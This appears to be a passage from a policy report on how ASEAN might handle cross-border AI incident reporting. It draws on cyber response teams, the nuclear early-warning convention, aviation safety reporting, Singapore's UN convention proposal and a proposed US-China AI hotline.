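Cyber response teams are the most practical alternative because ASEAN already has them. Their staff are used to sharing details of a weakness in confidence until someone fixes it, which suits AI reports that could help attackers. But the teams would be little help with the wrong doses in the example, which involve no intrusion.

The nuclear convention addresses a gap that the cyber teams can't fill. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must promptly warn, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any country that a radioactive release may affect. Under an AI version, if a model developed in the United States or China had a dangerous fault, the country where it was developed would have to warn Laos. No current American or European law requires such warnings to countries outside the EU.

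The convention has an advantage that AI incident reporting lacks, because radiation is easy to detect from a distance. In 1986 Swedish monitors picked up fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. In the reporting model, q is high for a large nuclear release, so hiding one makes little sense. An AI incident may leave no trace that a neighbour can measure, so a host state could stay silent with less risk.

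*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes interest in another part of nuclear law, the rules on who pays after an accident. These rules often make the plant's operator liable, limit the amount it owes and require insurance. A similar rule for AI could stop developers and deployers from blaming each other while an injured patient waits. A limit on liability would also reduce L and make reporting less frightening, but victims would be paid too little if the limit were too low.

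Aviation has the most experience of encouraging people to admit mistakes. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator. Pilots therefore don't have to send them to the body that could punish them. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to follow aviation by separating AI incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators.

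International aviation rules also offer a way to deal with unequal capacity. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. Similarly, Laos could lead an AI investigation while specialists from the developer's home country take part. Laos would gain access to expertise without giving up control, which matters to ASEAN governments because they are protective of their sovereignty.

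Aviation reporting can be very complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American authorities receive reports of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But these collisions often leave a dent, and a trained crew or mechanic inspects the aircraft. AI is harder to monitor because people use it in almost every industry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases have no equivalent of aviation's specialist investigators.

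Each of these models handles some part of the problem better than ASEAN's health system does. The health record is most useful as evidence of how eleven governments with very different resources, and no authority above them, behave when they try to share bad news. The other models provide less evidence of this.

### Singapore's UN proposal and the US-China hotline

Singapore wants the United Nations to provide some of the missing global institutions. On 26 September 2026 its foreign minister, Balakrishnan, urged the General Assembly to consider every option, including a framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, compares such a convention to the UN's climate convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions for later cooperation. Balakrishnan named the IAEA and the International Telecommunication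 Union as models for a possible new standards body. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, called for a common legal framework in the same debate.

Balakrishnan's wording was more cautious than the headline. He asked countries to explore the idea of a convention and did not present a draft. A convention could eventually provide what ASEAN's AI channels lack, including focal points in every country and a body that can ask a government for answers. But agreeing on principles first can postpone the hardest questions, as happened with the Pandemic Agreement, whose annex is unfinished.

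A smaller step might be quicker. Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which would not require a treaty. It also finds that governance after a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions and expertise, and it cites the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

At their Washington summit on 25 September, Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed a formal dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to Yang, this amounted to an open line between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Officials were still discussing whether to include AI cooperation among the outcomes of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen,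 according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

Phar and Li (2026) warn in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that such a hotline would manage crises between the superpowers without protecting Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier AI. In the dosing example, Washington and Beijing would probably not treat overdoses in Vientiane as a national security matter, and nothing in the proposal described by Yang would require either government to tell Laos.

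An ASEAN channel would have the opposite weakness. Its members would hear about small incidents in the region, but the best evidence would remain with companies in the United States and China, the two countries on the hotline. ASEAN could build its own contacts now and ask both governments to send it warnings about models in use in the region. Its request would be more persuasive if members were already exchanging reports that the two governments wanted to see.
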